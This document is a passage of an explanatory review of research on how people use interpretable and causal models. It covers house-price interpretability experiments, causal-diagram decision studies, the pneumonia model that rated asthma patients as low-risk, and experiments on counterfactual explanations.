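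The account also has trouble explaining the results for the two-feature formula, which contains only three numbers. If the amount of detail was the problem, people with eight visible weights should have missed the error on apartment 12 more often than people with two, but in both experiments the people with two weights ended up closest to the bad price. Anchoring might explain this, since they were also best at guessing that price in advance. The fourth experiment removed that anchor but used only the two-feature model, so it didn't test whether the harm grows with the amount of detail.

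A different explanation is that people accept the answer because they can understand the formula. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each can check that the sum is right, and may then forget to ask whether the third bathroom is worth that much. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered a similar possibility, that people who understood the model better might follow it more closely. Both remedies would also work under this explanation, because a first estimate or a warning gives people grounds to doubt the sum. The message told people where the problem was, but its success doesn't show that they had overlooked the layout, because some may have noticed it and trusted the formula anyway.

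Data on where people looked, or recordings of them thinking aloud, could help decide between the two explanations, but the researchers collected neither. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026), a more recent theoretical paper, doesn't settle the question either, because it models overload mathematically but tests the idea only in computer simulations. The answer matters for step 4, the recommendation to prefer interpretable models. A cleaner display should fix the problem if overload is the cause, but if the formula persuades people because they understand it, making a model easier to understand could itself lead to over-reliance.

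### Later studies

No other team seems to have repeated the apartment experiments exactly. In the closest recent study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people forecast how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The model added up one curve for each of six features, such as temperature and time of day, so unlike in a straight-line formula, the effect of warmth could level off on hot days. Only some participants saw the curves. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to £5, which gave people more reason to pay attention than a flat fee does.

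Before making any forecasts, 180 of the participants had to make one final choice about whether to use the model. Those who saw the curves were slightly more likely to choose it and slightly more accurate, but both differences could have been due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles did increase its use. Bohlen and colleagues divided the 180 people among four groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of showing the curves. Still, their result fits the earlier finding that people who can see how a model works don't reliably follow it more. They did not include any cases like the three-bathroom apartment, so the finding about missed errors comes only from the original experiments.

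Of the 68 people who beat the bicycle model, 67 had access to its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a model's advice, even though the average participant in the apartment experiments would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

A linear formula may also be harder to understand than its label suggests. *Comparables XAI* (2026), which includes a task on estimating house prices, reports that some participants with less technical backgrounds struggled to make sense of a linear regression's factors. It instead shows people similar properties, with the model's prediction and the real price for each. One participant noticed that the model had priced all the similar cases too low, and raised their own estimate to compensate. This display gives people evidence of the model's errors even if they don't understand its formula, and it could have exposed the bathroom problem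 if the records contained a few similar apartments.

### What a bathroom is worth

The four experiments did not test step 2, because participants were never asked what causes an apartment's price, or even what would change the model's prediction. Catching the error on apartment 12 may well involve causal reasoning about the world, though. The weight of $350,000 per bathroom describes how prices differ between apartments with more and fewer bathrooms, and much of that difference presumably comes from things that go along with bathrooms, such as better buildings and fittings. Carving two extra bathrooms out of a small apartment would not make it worth $700,000 more. The results don't show whether a participant who marked the price down reasoned this way or just remembered that the one-bedroom apartments in the practice round were cheaper.

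The eight-feature model was even easier to misread because it gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Anyone who took the weights for causal effects would conclude that an extra room lowers an apartment's price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed the model less because this weight confused them or looked like a mistake.

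A small trial before the third experiment suggests that people carry a model's weights into their own beliefs about prices. Participants estimated each apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their estimate before moving to the next apartment. People who saw the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates close to the model's predictions, which they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the weights from earlier apartments, so they redesigned the experiment to have participants make all their first estimates before seeing the model.

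Professionals may be influenced in the same way. Bauer et al. (2023) asked people who work in real estate to estimate listing prices for real German apartments, and gave some of them explanations of how features had affected the model's prediction. The explanations changed how much weight the professionals gave to different pieces of information. For ordinary apartments, learning from a model this way can help, because the formula is a decent rule of thumb. But a person who has learned from it that every bathroom is worth $350,000 has also learned its mistake, so their judgement is no longer an independent check on the model.

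## Making decisions with small and large causal diagrams

Participants in the apartment experiments never had to say what causes a price. An experimenter can test whether complexity makes people worse at reasoning about causes in the world by giving them causal information directly, varying the amount, and asking them to choose an action. Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and Jessecae Marsh, a cognitive psychologist, have been running such experiments with several colleagues.

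Most of them use causal diagrams, which are boxes joined by arrows from causes to effects. A small one might have three boxes in a row, with a minus arrow from "seeing food ads" to "healthy diet" and a plus arrow from "healthy diet" to "healthy weight". So seeing fewer ads should improve someone's diet and, through it, their weight. Unlike a weight in the apartment model, an arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second.

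### Advice for Jane and Bob

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked people to advise a fictional student, Jane, who wanted to avoid gaining weight in her first year of college. She could take a 30-minute walk every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid hanging out with friends, or watch less TV. The researchers counted the diet as the right answer. Some of the 1,718 participants saw only the question, some also read a short text about what affects weight, and some saw the same information as a diagram. The text and the diagram both made people do worse. Of those who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram.

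The wrong answers suggest that people used the diagram, but used the wrong part of it. The diagram included exercise as a cause of healthy weight, and the share of people who chose to walk for half an hour a week rose from 9.1% without the diagram to 14.5% with it, although that was less exercise than the diagram recommended. Avoiding friends matched an indirect cause in the diagram, and the share who chose it rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. Watching less TV didn't match any box, and about 1% chose it with or without the diagram.

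A second experiment was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, wants to avoid insulin injections, and is about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The best option was to order a chicken salad and ask his friends to go for a bike ride. This time the diagram, which was simpler than Jane's, helped people who didn't have diabetes. A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and got similar results:

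| Question | No causal information | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight | 88.8% right | 80.1% right |
| Jane's weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's diabetes (people without diabetes) | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, repeated (people without diabetes) | 66.9% | 86.6% |

Confidence changed in the same way. The diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about Jane from 83% to 70% and raised the share who were very confident about Bob from 42% to 69%.

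Zheng and colleagues concluded that causal information helps people in unfamiliar situations and can hurt them in familiar ones, but there is little direct evidence on the effect of experience. Among people who had type 2 diabetes themselves, 8 of 13 were right about Bob without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a fourth experiment, with a new diabetes question, all seven people with diabetes who saw no causal information were right, compared with 5 of the 12 who saw it. That difference is probably real, but the groups were very small and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. People without diabetes gained nothing overall from causal information on the new question.

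The fourth experiment also included a question about reducing the risk in a retirement portfolio. Causal information lowered the share of right answers from 70% to 58%, and the drop occurred whether or not people had ever made choices about a retirement plan. So if familiarity is what matters, it isn't the same as personal experience. The participants could read causal information, since they got about 80% of questions right about an imaginary conveyor belt, musical robots or mind-reading aliens. But everybody received causal information for those questions, because they could only have guessed without it, so the evidence that it helps in unfamiliar situations comes from the scenario about Bob's dinner.

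### Novices who did worse

*Tell me something I don't know* weakens the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Kleinberg and Marsh wrote five new questions about preventing and managing diabetes, and drew two diagrams with at most six factors each. People without diabetes were right 74.8% of the time with no diagram and 60.1% with one, although a diagram had helped the same kind of people with Bob's question. One difference is that each diagram now covered several questions, so some of its boxes were irrelevant to any given decision.

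Another group had to explain in detail how people develop and manage diabetes before they saw any of these questions. This lowered their average rating of their own understanding from 4.63 to 4.24 on a seven-point scale. It also removed the diagram's harm, since they were right about 71% of the time with or without the diagram. In a second experiment, a quiz of 24 true-or-false questions about diabetes had the same effect, even when people didn't learn their scores.

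Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that people who have noticed gaps in their knowledge may be more ready to fill them from a diagram. But in both experiments, these people were no more accurate with the diagram than without one, so they may instead have decided they didn't need it.

### Cutting the diagram down

Kleinberg and Marsh's *It's Complicated* tested whether removing irrelevant boxes from a causal diagram helps people answer questions correctly. The large diagram showed the causes of body weight and was adapted from a British government map of obesity with more than 100 factors. For each of three questions, there was also a small diagram of two to four boxes, containing only the path to the right answer. The 263 participants were right 84% of the time with the small diagrams and 68% with the large one. They did no better with the large diagram than with no diagram.

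They ran the same comparison with an alien dance-off, in which some aliens make others dance faster or slower. People were right 81% of the time with the small diagrams and 63% with the full one. Nobody has prior beliefs about how the aliens affect each other, so a large diagram can evidently cause mistakes even when it doesn't conflict with such beliefs.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the full diagram but coloured the relevant path orange. This raised accuracy on the weight questions from 62% to 76%. People without a diagram scored 65%, but the difference between them and people with the highlighted diagram could be due to chance. With the aliens, highlighting made no clear difference.

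The small diagrams may also have succeeded because they gave away the answer. A diagram that contains only the path to the right option is a strong hint, and people can follow it without reasoning about causes. A fourth question shows how strongly a small diagram could influence people's choices. Daniel wants to lose weight, and his options include adding vegetables to his weekend recipes and fast-forwarding through TV commercials. With no diagram, 96% of people recommended the vegetables. With a small diagram showing that food ads affect diet, which affects weight, only 44% did, and 55% recommended skipping the commercials. With the full diagram, 85% still chose the vegetables.

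Eating vegetables is at least as good a plan as skipping commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh warn that small diagrams can steer people toward distant causes. A good test of whether small diagrams improve reasoning would include some that show only the path to a poor option, to see whether people notice. Whoever chooses which part of a causal model to show has a lot of influence over people's decisions.

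### From two boxes to eleven

In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg varied the size of the diagrams in smaller steps. They gave 598 people eight everyday decisions, such as how a startup founder who works more than 60 hours a week should manage his time. The best answer was to hire more employees and delegate technical tasks. The smallest diagram had a single arrow from delegation to effective time management, and the larger ones kept that link and added detail around it.

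| Boxes in the diagram | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

Korshakova and colleagues describe the decline as linear, and a straight line does fit, although there is little decline among diagrams with fewer than seven boxes. The total drop is six percentage points. Every participant saw a diagram, so we can't tell from this experiment whether eleven boxes are worse than none.

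Feedback loops also make a diagram more complex, but they improved people's decisions. In a second experiment with 797 people, half of the diagrams contained a feedback loop, meaning two boxes that each affect the other. For example, staying focused helps with managing time, and managing time well helps with staying focused. People were right 74% of the time with a loop and 69% without one, for diagrams with the same numbers of boxes and arrows. The number of boxes therefore doesn't fully explain how hard a diagram is to use. The researchers suggest that loops prompt people to think about the system as a whole.

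The content of the extra boxes probably matters too. Kleinberg and Marsh ran another series of experiments on topics ranging from buying a house to voter turnout. A little extra detail made a very simple model "all but useless", according to a media release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Kleinberg works. Adding two boxes lowered accuracy from about 75% to 63%, a much steeper fall than in the experiment on size. Some of the added boxes were relevant to the wrong answers. The researchers had expected this to help people rule those answers out, but it may have drawn attention to them instead.

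In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh describe a tension between the information people want and the information they can use effectively. In their last experiment on everyday topics, 800 people chose which causal diagram, if any, to see before each decision. They picked the smallest diagram 42% of the time, a larger one 37% of the time, and none 21% of the time. Accuracy was 80% with the smallest diagram, 70% with the full one and 65% with none. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people who made each choice, since the researchers no longer assigned the diagrams at random. More confident participants were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

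### Limited attention and existing beliefs

One proposed explanation for these results is that working memory is limited, so people can actively handle only a small amount of information at once. This would explain the results of the alien dance-off, where only the diagram could have made the task difficult. But none of these experiments measured working memory, and participants didn't have to remember the diagram because they could look at it while they answered. Highlighting also helped with the weight questions even though it removed nothing from the page, so the main difficulty there seems to have been working out which part of the diagram to use.

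The other explanation is that causal information conflicts with what people already believe. Kleinberg suggests in the media release that someone deciding what to eat may have many preconceptions that make it harder to use the information they are given. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by asking 337 people to write down how they made four decisions about health and money. Causal information again made people less accurate. They were right 62% of the time without it, 54% when it was given as text and 50% when it was given as a diagram.

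Without causal information, people who mentioned their prior knowledge or experience tended to do better. Among people given a diagram, these remarks were less common and were not associated with correct answers. Among those who read a text, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, while people whose beliefs didn't match it at all did better. Kleinberg and colleagues think a partial match may be the hardest case because people try to reconcile their beliefs with the text, whereas those who see no match can ignore it. The study was exploratory and these are correlations, so the people with partly matching beliefs may have differed in other ways.

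Some of the written answers also raise doubts about the scoring. One participant considered a healthy diet the hardest change to make because it is an everyday activity, while another called it one of the easier options. A person who recommends exercise because they expect Jane to give up on a diet may understand the causes of weight well, but their answer still counts as a mistake.

The two explanations are compatible, and a newer experiment on managing diabetes suggests that both may be partly right. In *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025) report that people who knew more made better decisions, while people who thought they knew more made worse ones. Simpler diagrams led to higher accuracy regardless of prior knowledge.

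### From diagrams to predictions

Together, these experiments are decent evidence that people make worse causal decisions when they have more causal information to sort through. This supports a version of step 2, but not the one behind the usual worry about AI. The participants saw a whole causal model, which the researchers had based on established guidance, and had trouble finding the part they needed, whereas a person using an opaque model sees no mechanism at all.

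The participants most like that person are those without a diagram, who had to rely on what they already knew. They did about as well as people with the full diagram of body weight, and better than people with the diagrams in the earlier weight and retirement questions. By analogy, an opaque model might leave people's own causal knowledge undisturbed, and a long display of its workings might get in the way, as visible weights sometimes seemed to do in the apartment experiments. The analogy is limited because no participant received a prediction to follow or reject, so step 3 remains untested here.

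Researchers who build algorithms for finding causes in data have rarely asked whether people can use the results. Korshakova and colleagues reviewed 234 papers on these algorithms from five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022, and found none that measured how well people could do a task using the output.

The benefit of small diagrams may not carry over to small predictive models either. That benefit depended on the arrows being correct, because people readily acted on whatever cause a small diagram showed them. A short points score looks just as easy to act on, but its points reflect only associations.

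## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

In the 1990s, a computer program at the University of Pittsburgh analysed thousands of hospital records and produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that acted on it could have let people die. Supporters of interpretable models often cite the case, because the researchers found the problem in a model they could read and then rejected a neural network they couldn't. The case shows that treating an association as a cause can be dangerous, but it wasn't an experiment, and nobody measured how well the researchers understood their models.

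### A project to treat more people at home

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and people are usually more comfortable. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they used the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had admitted with pneumonia. About 11% of the patients died. Each record had 46 features from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

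The eight models performed almost equally well on the project's measure. For each model, the researchers took the patients it rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. The error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether the researchers took the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%. The neural network had about 600 weights, while the smallest model was a weighted sum of nine features.

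The network looks better on AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, and scored 0.86 to logistic regression's 0.77 on a second set.

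The second gap is weak evidence about readable models in general. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that second set, which covers 2,287 patients and counts severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. The best network scored 0.863, but a set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The logistic regression had scored 0.829 when the researchers fitted it to half as many patients. They suspect its drop to 0.774 came from how they selected its features.

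### The rule and the decision

The program that learned the asthma rule was a rule learner, which searches records for if-then rules that predict an outcome. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, wrote that the ideal model would be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper. One of their published rules rates patients under 23 as low-risk if they have enough oxygen in their blood. Their paper and the 1997 paper list asthma as a patient feature, but neither reports a rule that asthma lowers risk, so the story comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project.

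Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a real pattern. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals would have admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

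If the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural network had almost certainly found it too. The team could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive treatment, in which case the network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the team could correct that by changing one weight.

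This case doesn't fit well with step 3 of the claim, that people follow models they don't understand. These researchers refused to use the network because they couldn't follow its calculation. But they were experts who also had a readable model of the same data, and a busy doctor who saw only the network's predictions would have had less reason to be suspicious.

### Right about the records, wrong for the decision

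The following numbers are invented. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year and puts everyone with asthma in intensive care:

| Invented patients | Number | Usual care | Deaths with usual care | Deaths if they all stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 5 (5%) | 25 (25%) |
| No asthma | 900 | Ordinary ward | 99 (11%) | 117 (13%) |

A model fitted to this hospital's records predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. Both figures are correct, and tests on new patients will confirm them as long as the hospital keeps treating people the same way. To save money, the hospital then sends home the 100 patients with the lowest predicted risk. These are all the patients with asthma, and 25 of them die instead of 5. If it had sent home 100 of the other patients, 13 would have died instead of 11.

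The model estimates the probability of death given a patient's features *and the care such patients usually get*. The decision depends on a different quantity:

P(death if sent home) − P(death if admitted).

That is 20 percentage points for patients with asthma and 2 for the others, so the patients with the lowest predicted risk are the ones who most need to be in hospital. This is confounding through treatment, because asthma changes how doctors treat people. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because this hospital admits every patient with asthma and the last column would stay empty for them.

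Someone who only wants to know how many patients will die under usual care doesn't need the last column. Caruana gives the example of an insurer setting prices, which would be better off using a model that predicts lower risk for asthma patients.

The researchers knew about the general problem. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that using their models to choose who stays at home required assuming that hospital patients with a very low probability of death would also have had a very low one at home. They added that randomly assigning severely ill patients to home treatment would be unethical. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

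The second dataset included people treated at home, but the assumption was still necessary. In the test, the best network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, 132 of whom doctors had admitted. Cooper and colleagues (2005) estimate that following the network could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year, but they acknowledge that this figure assumes those patients would have done just as well at home.

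### One curve for each feature

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model, the same broad type as the bicycle-rental model described earlier. It has a separate curve for each feature. To make a prediction, it reads a number off each curve and adds them up:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

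Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The pneumonia model's curves can take almost any shape, and the fitting method builds them from many small decision trees. Each curve averages zero across the patients used for fitting, so its value shows how much a feature raises (positive) or lowers (negative) a patient's risk relative to the average.

For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds 1 and an 86-year-old patient's other features add nothing, the score is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30%. Without the fever, it would be −1.85, or about 14%.

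The most accurate version of the model also has terms for ten pairs of features, which the researchers display as heat maps. One of them shows that cancer raises the risk most for the youngest patients. These are the AUC scores on the test patients, with the old network's score worked out from its reported lead over logistic regression:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 |
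| LogitBoost (many small models added together) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |
| Neural network from the 1990s | about 0.86 |

On these records, then, a readable model was about as accurate as the network that the team had rejected.

The asthma problem was easy to see because one graph shows everything the simple additive model does with asthma, and it shows a lower score for people who have it. In the 1997 network, asthma was one of 63 inputs to eight hidden units, and its effect on the prediction could vary from patient to patient. Few people could work out the larger additive model's output from its 56 terms in their heads, so it might do badly in a test of forward simulation. But a doctor can check its graphs one at a time. That gets harder as models grow. A second model, which predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, had more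 than 4,000 terms, and the researchers examined only the most important ones for three patients.

The graphs also showed patterns the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more intensive care. Caruana believes the old network had learned such patterns, although the rule learner had not. People who check a readable model can therefore be falsely reassured about an opaque one fitted to the same records, because the opaque model may have learned patterns that the readable one did not.

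Opaque models are also easier to inspect than they were in the 1990s. Anyone who can run a network can change "no asthma" to "asthma" and see how the prediction changes. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, probed clinical models with planted flaws in this way. It could query the models but not look inside them, and it found the flaws in 96% of runs. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all of them. The language model was much less successful at finding facts about patients. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients, about the same rate as for the clinical models' own strongest interactions.

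### The knowledge came from the doctors

Nothing in the asthma graph shows that it is misleading. Doctors accepted the cancer graph, which has the same format and shows a higher risk, because it agreed with what they knew, and they questioned the asthma graph because it didn't. Their explanation also came from outside the model, whose features describe patients around the time of admission, not the treatment they later received. The 2015 paper presents the explanation as fact, but in Caruana's later account the doctors only thought it probable.

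This kind of check works best when the confounding reverses the direction of an effect. Suppose intensive care had cut deaths among the invented asthma patients to 12% instead of 5%. The graph would then show asthma raising the risk slightly, as a doctor would expect, so the doctor might not notice how much these patients depend on treatment.

Caruana and colleagues warn that it is tempting to read their model's graphs causally because they are so easy to understand. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might arise because doctors treat the very old differently, but they also say that either jump could be an accident of the data.

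Correcting a graph also takes judgement. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for editing additive models and worked with a physician on their team to edit the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, so that it neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. They call this edit conservative because the right score may well be positive, and say that finding it would take further experiments. It can't be found by testing the model on the hospital records, because the test patients received the same kind of care as the patients used for fitting. A model that wrongly treats asthma as protective may therefore score better on them than a corrected one.

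Caruana says that deleting asthma from the records before fitting the model doesn't solve the problem. This is probably because other features, such as wheezing, are correlated with asthma, so their curves would absorb some of its effect. Changing the asthma graph after fitting doesn't affect the other curves.

People can also disagree about what needs correcting. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model, which gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because these applicants had little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, while another wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that people could use the tool to add whatever relationship they liked.

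### Readable and still confounded

Some associations are so clearly not causal that anyone can tell. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) mentions an intensive care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. But recognizing that asthma doesn't protect pneumonia patients requires some medical knowledge, and in less familiar subjects even an expert may not notice that a factor in a readable model predicts the outcome without causing it.

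*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* demonstrates this with an invented factory, where the true causes are known because the researcher wrote the equations. The task is to predict how much energy a production batch uses. Larger batches use more energy and need more workers, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. All the models that used every feature, including the readable ones, still gave substantial weight to the number of workers. One method, which searches for a short formula, found one that uses productivity and the number of workers but not batch size. A manager could fully understand that formula and still wrongly conclude that cutting staff would save energy.

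The study proposes building causal knowledge into the model. Someone first draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. A separate readable model then predicts each variable from its direct causes alone, so the model for energy use can't include the number of workers. To predict energy use if every batch had 300 units, the computer sets the batch size to 300, recalculates everything it affects, and then predicts the energy use. An ordinary model changes the batch size but leaves the number of workers as it was.

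Both kinds of additive model were very accurate on ordinary predictions, with total errors of 0.22% of actual energy use for the ordinary model and 0.15% for the causal one. For predictions of what would happen with batches of 300, the ordinary model's error rose to 10.2%, while the causal model's rose only to 0.41%. A standard accuracy test therefore gave almost no indication of how large the ordinary model's error would be on a causal question.

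The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark datasets created by other researchers. The typical error on what-if questions was 105% for the causal additive model and 112% for the ordinary one, so neither was very useful. The study also gave the causal models the correct graph in every test. In practice, people have to draw the graph from what they know or infer it from data, and they may get it wrong.

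For pneumonia, the graph would need an arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. Only someone with the doctors' knowledge could have drawn these arrows. The 46 features don't include intensive care, so the graph would also have shown that the records lacked a variable the decision depended on. The 2026 study didn't test whether people understand such models or make better decisions with them.

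## How counterfactual explanations change beliefs about cause

The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had medical training and a model they could read. Someone refused a bank loan usually has no comparable expertise and can't read the model. They may get only a counterfactual explanation, which can be true of the model but useless as advice. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with a total of 364 people to test whether people take such explanations as advice anyway.

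### An office plant and a pay rise

In the first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland read that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for their help. A control group of 30 read nothing about AI. A second group of 31 read that an AI system had used several facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000, a figure close to the British median. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for each fact. For example, one explanation said that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted that he earned £30,000 or more.

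No real AI produced these statements. Tešić and Hahn made up nine facts so that some would plausibly cause higher pay (an advanced degree), some would seem irrelevant (an office plant, a smart watch), and some would look like results of high pay (expensive clothes, a rented penthouse).

Everyone answered three questions about each fact on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, the questions were whether they would expect employees with one to have higher salaries, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom buy one in the hope of raising his salary. The first question is about prediction and the last is about cause, so someone who distinguishes between the two can rate the penthouse high on the first and low on the last.

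People who had read the explanations were more willing to recommend acting on the facts than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone had no clear effect on recommendations (p = 0.74). Adding the explanations to the prediction had no clear effect on answers to the first question (p = 0.36). So the explanations made people more willing to tell Tom to buy a plant without making them noticeably more convinced that plant owners earn more. Recommendations about the degree and the choice between public and private sector didn't differ clearly between the groups, perhaps because they were already high.

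The effect was small, with people's group accounting for about 3% of the variation in their recommendations. The usual formula for this test gives 3% if the researchers counted each person's nine ratings separately, for a total of 837, but 28% if they counted only the 93 people. They therefore seem to have treated the ratings as independent. But some people probably recommend everything more readily than others do, so the p-values may make the result look more certain than it is.

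The story may also have contributed. Participants read that they had found the AI while looking for ways to help Tom, so some may have taken its explanations as a hint about what the researchers wanted them to recommend.

### A warning about correlation

The second experiment had 271 participants and used the same three groups, but half of each group also read a note. For those with explanations, the note warned that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about correlations too. They saw the note on its own page and again before the questions.

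Among people without the note, explanations again increased recommendations compared with seeing only the prediction, though less clearly than before (p = 0.02, from tables in Tešić and Hahn's preprint). This time, people who saw only the prediction also recommended more than the control group did.

The note lowered recommendations among people who had seen explanations (p = 0.01), to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction. Recommendations in both groups were still higher than in the control group, and the note had no detectable effect on people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.39). The warning seems to have removed the added effect of the explanations, but people still seem to have treated an AI's use of a factor as some reason to act on it. The sessions averaged about nine minutes, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would remember the warning a week later.

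### From "if" to "because"

Tešić and Hahn base their explanation for the effect on how people ordinarily talk about causes. Under the counterfactual theory of causation, saying that one event caused another means roughly that the second would not have happened without the first. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) describes this theory as prominent in philosophy and psychology.

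People often blame something more for an outcome when an alternative would have changed that outcome. Suppose a runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and she loses the race. People tend to blame the painkiller if they know she could have taken another one without that side effect. They blame the painkiller she took less if the other one would also have tired her, because she would still have lost.

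Now compare two statements about Tom:

- If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a higher salary.
- If Tom had owned an office plant, he would have had a higher salary.

The claim about the model's prediction is true whenever the explanation describes the model correctly, but the claim about actual pay is true only if plants raise pay. A listener can turn the first claim into the second by dropping a few words. People hope to hear the second because they ask for explanations partly to learn what to do.

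This account is plausible, but the experiments didn't test the effect of the wording on its own. No participant read that the AI had predicted a low salary *because* Tom had no office plant, and that wording might have led to the same advice.

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin compared "if" explanations with "because" explanations, but they measured how well people predicted an AI's decisions, not people's beliefs about the world. Participants used an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. For each of 16 drinkers, they saw facts such as weight and units of alcohol, the app's decision and an explanation. Some read, for example, that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach, while others read that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full one. Another group used a chemical-safety app with the same logic but unfamiliar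 technical terms.

In the first of four experiments, 177 people rated the explanations and then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases. They found the "if" explanations more helpful, but these did not make their predictions more accurate. Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the facts were about them and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time the "if" explanations brought their decisions closer to the app's, but only when the app's decision was good news, such as being under the limit. When the news was bad, "because" explanations worked better. In both cases the better explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome, so mentioning the danger may matter more than the choice between "if" and "because".

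In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. After seeing 16 such cases, people predicted the alcohol app's new decisions correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They apparently expected the app to be sensible despite what they had seen it do. This is the reverse of the office-plant mistake, because people drew conclusions about the model from what they knew about the world. They scored 52% on the chemicals, which they knew nothing about.

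### Ranges instead of single values

The Dublin experiments had no group without explanations, so they can't show that either wording is better than no explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model that averages many decision trees. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw feature attributions, ordinary counterfactual explanations or interval counterfactuals, which give a range rather than a single value for a feature. For example, an ordinary counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted €50,000 less if the house had 95 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual might give a range of 90 to 100 square metres.

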